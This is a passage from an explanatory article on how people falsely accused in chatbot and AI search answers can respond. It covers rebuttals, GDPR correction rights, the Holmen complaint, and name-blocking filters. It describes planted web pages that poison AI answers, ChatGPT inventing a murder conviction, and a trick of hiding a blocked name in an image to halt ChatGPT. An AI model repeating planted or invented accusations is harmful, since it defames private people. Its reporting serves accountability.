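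Google could extend this to planted claims. After verifying one complaint from Marrowfield, it could demote unknown sites in searches for his name if they repeat the fraud accusation. It would have to identify him by more than his name, or the policy would also protect another Tobin Marrowfield who really had defrauded customers.

### Publishing a rebuttal

Marrowfield can publish his own page stating that the court named by the three websites has no such case, with a link to the court's register. So little exists about him online that one more page could make a difference, and models handle false claims better when somebody has published a fact-check. An article in the local paper would carry more weight than his own denial.

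A rebuttal has to repeat the accusation, so it may alarm customers who had never heard the claim. A separate page is therefore safer than a notice on Tobin Marrowfield's home page. The model may also fail to retrieve the rebuttal for some questions. A search for "Was Tobin Marrowfield convicted of fraud?" should bring it up, but "Is Tobin Marrowfield reliable?" might bring up only an accusation.

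The rebuttal matters more because OpenAI now uses web search to process correction requests. The search is meant to let its models retrieve current public information about the person, according to OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026). In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators who had investigated older ChatGPT models reported that OpenAI hadn't given everyone an easy and effective way to correct or delete their personal information.

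This makes sense when a model has invented something or its training data is out of date, because the web is likely to be more accurate than the model. In Marrowfield's case, the error came from the web. If he asks OpenAI for a correction, ChatGPT may search again and find the same three websites, and his rebuttal may be the only page that contradicts them.

OpenAI also told the regulators that it masks personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in the public data it uses for training. That protects privacy, but it probably leaves its models with even less information that could contradict a planted page about a private person.

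### Data protection rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, gives people rights against controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use their personal data.

The accuracy principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 lets people demand that inaccurate data about them be corrected or incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement. Article 17 lets them demand erasure on certain grounds, such as unlawful use of the data. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, so a politician can't simply use it to delete reports of a real conviction.

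These rights are easy to apply to a customer database, where a company can find and change a person's entry, but a language model has no such entry. *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a complaint about access to data held by OpenAI. The company explained that its training data was not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this wouldn't find every mention of somebody. It found no instances of the complainant's email address and agreed to filter their verified data out of future training. The complaint took 19 months to close.

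#### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and that they had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said that he had tried to murder his third son and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

He has never faced a criminal charge. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), the answer mixed an invented crime with true details, including his home town and the fact that he has three sons. The model produced the false claim without anyone having planted it.

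Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to produce accurate results about him, and suggested a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web, which noyb acknowledged might make the false story less likely to reappear.

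The privacy group noyb had tried to keep the case out of Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office. It argued that the office mainly handled sales, and it accused the Irish regulator of protecting companies through inaction. By the end of June 2025, the Irish regulator was leading the case. According to noyb, the complaint was still pending 20 months after filing, and the last step in noyb's public log was from June 2025.

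An earlier complaint by the group, filed in Austria in April 2024, has also moved slowly. It concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The group said OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date because correcting it wasn't possible, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). The complaint also went to Ireland and was still pending 19 months after filing, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

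#### When the claim comes from a page

Retraining the model, as Holmen's complaint requests, would do little for Marrowfield, because the model retrieves the false claim from a web page each time somebody asks about him. His case is easier in one respect, because he can give OpenAI three web addresses and ask it to stop using them in answers about him, whereas OpenAI may be unable to find what caused the Holmen story.

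The company might reply that its data is accurate because the claim that he was convicted does appear on three websites. That defence seems weak if the answer presents the conviction as fact. It is stronger if the answer attributes the claim to the websites, although a customer who asks about a conviction wants to know whether Marrowfield was actually convicted. No regulator seems to have ruled on this.

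The nearest guidance comes from rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on ordinary search engines. Since 2014 people have been able to ask a search engine to remove links from the results of searches for their name. The page can still appear in other searches, such as one for fraudulent floor layers in Marrowfield's town. In 2022 the court ruled that a person who wants a link removed because they say the page is false has to show that a significant part of it is manifestly inaccurate, using evidence they can reasonably obtain. They don't need a court judgment first, and the search engine doesn't have to investigate for itself.

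Complete erasure could even make Marrowfield's position worse. If a company removed everything it could find about him, it would also lose his trade directory entry and his rebuttal, and the next planted page would be its only source about him. He needs the company to remove one claim and keep a record that the claim is false, which requires keeping some data about him.

### Blocking

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through an answer, showed an error message and ended the session. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that caused the same failure, which it attributes to a filter outside the language model.

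The first of these was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed wrongdoing by others. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Another was Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert who had posted about using the GDPR to have his data deleted. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded to his request by blocking his name.

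Nobody outside OpenAI has established why it blocked the name David Mayer. The company first said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, according to the AI Incident Database. It later removed the block and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

ChatGPT's filter on the name David Mayer affected everyone called that, probably hundreds or thousands of people. A teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also let strangers interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put the name in barely legible text in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. Ars Technica suggested that a website could keep ChatGPT from processing its pages by including a blocked name.

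If OpenAI blocked Marrowfield's name, ChatGPT would stop calling him a fraudster, but it also couldn't recommend him to anyone looking for a floor layer, which might be enough to satisfy his enemy.

Microsoft's remedy was narrower. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company. NPR doesn't report whether Microsoft blocked only those wordings or the wider topics. Users still get the ordinary links, which for Marrowfield include the planted pages. Google said it had updated some of its responses to NPR's questions. In 2021, Google wrote that it doesn't "fix" individual queries, because they often point to a problem that affects many others.

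| What the company blocks | How the false claim can return | What else disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The name | Through another company's chatbot | Everything true about him and others with his name |
| The query | Through a reworded question | Any accurate part of the summary |
| The three pages | Through a copy at a new address | Anything true on those pages |
| The fraud claim about this Marrowfield | Through a new accusation | A real fraud conviction, if he later gets one |

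Blocking the claim does the least unintended harm and still works when somebody copies the page or rewords the question. OpenAI seems to have something similar. According to the OIPC of Alberta, the company can stop specific personal details about a public figure from appearing in ChatGPT's answers while leaving other information available. Marrowfield isn't a public figure, but there is no obvious reason to deny him the same protection.

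### What proof should a complaint need?

Real fraudsters would want that protection too. Companies such as Eliminalia have used false complaints to hide true reports from search engines, and a chatbot's complaint form could be misused in the same way. If a complaint led to a name block, the chatbot might also be unable to discuss any article that mentioned the fraudster.

Like defamation law, the GDPR gives companies a reason to approve doubtful requests, because they can be fined up to 4% of global annual turnover for a confirmed breach, according to TechCrunch. *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* recounts that Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, similarly called the incentives under Europe's right to be forgotten "clearly lopsided" towards removal. His own name was on ChatGPT's blocked list, though he hadn't asked for that.

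Suppose 1,000 people complain that a chatbot wrongly says they have a conviction, and 300 of them really have one. A company that approves every complaint hides 300 true convictions. If the company first searches the relevant court records, and the search finds 80% of real convictions, it hides only 60 and still helps the 700 honest complainants.

A complaint should therefore include something the company can check. Marrowfield should prove who he is, identify the exact claim and the pages that make it, and point out that the court they name has no such case. Many countries also issue people a certificate of their own criminal record, which is useful evidence but may leave out old convictions.

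In Munich, the publishers relied on a sworn statement from the Association of German Publishers and Booksellers that the publishers had no connection with the dubious companies, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. This was better evidence than a denial from the publishers alone. But the statement didn't mention a debt collection firm that the Overview had also linked to them, and they lost on that point because LG München I considered the claim too mild to make Google prove it. For several of the more damaging claims, the court put the burden of proof on Google and held that reviews by unknown users weren't enough.

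That is stricter on the company than the 2022 ruling on search links, and it suits generated answers better because the company's own system wrote the accusation. Marrowfield can't prove that no court anywhere has convicted him. Once he shows that the named court has no record of the case, the company should have to find better evidence than three anonymous websites or stop repeating the claim.

Article 18 of the GDPR lets people restrict most uses of disputed data while the controller verifies its accuracy. Without a short deadline for that check, a fraudster could keep accurate information out of answers for weeks by filling in a form. The company could reduce that risk by searching the court's records on the day the complaint arrives and continuing to report any conviction it finds. It should also repeat the search from time to time after it blocks a claim, because the person could be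 convicted later.
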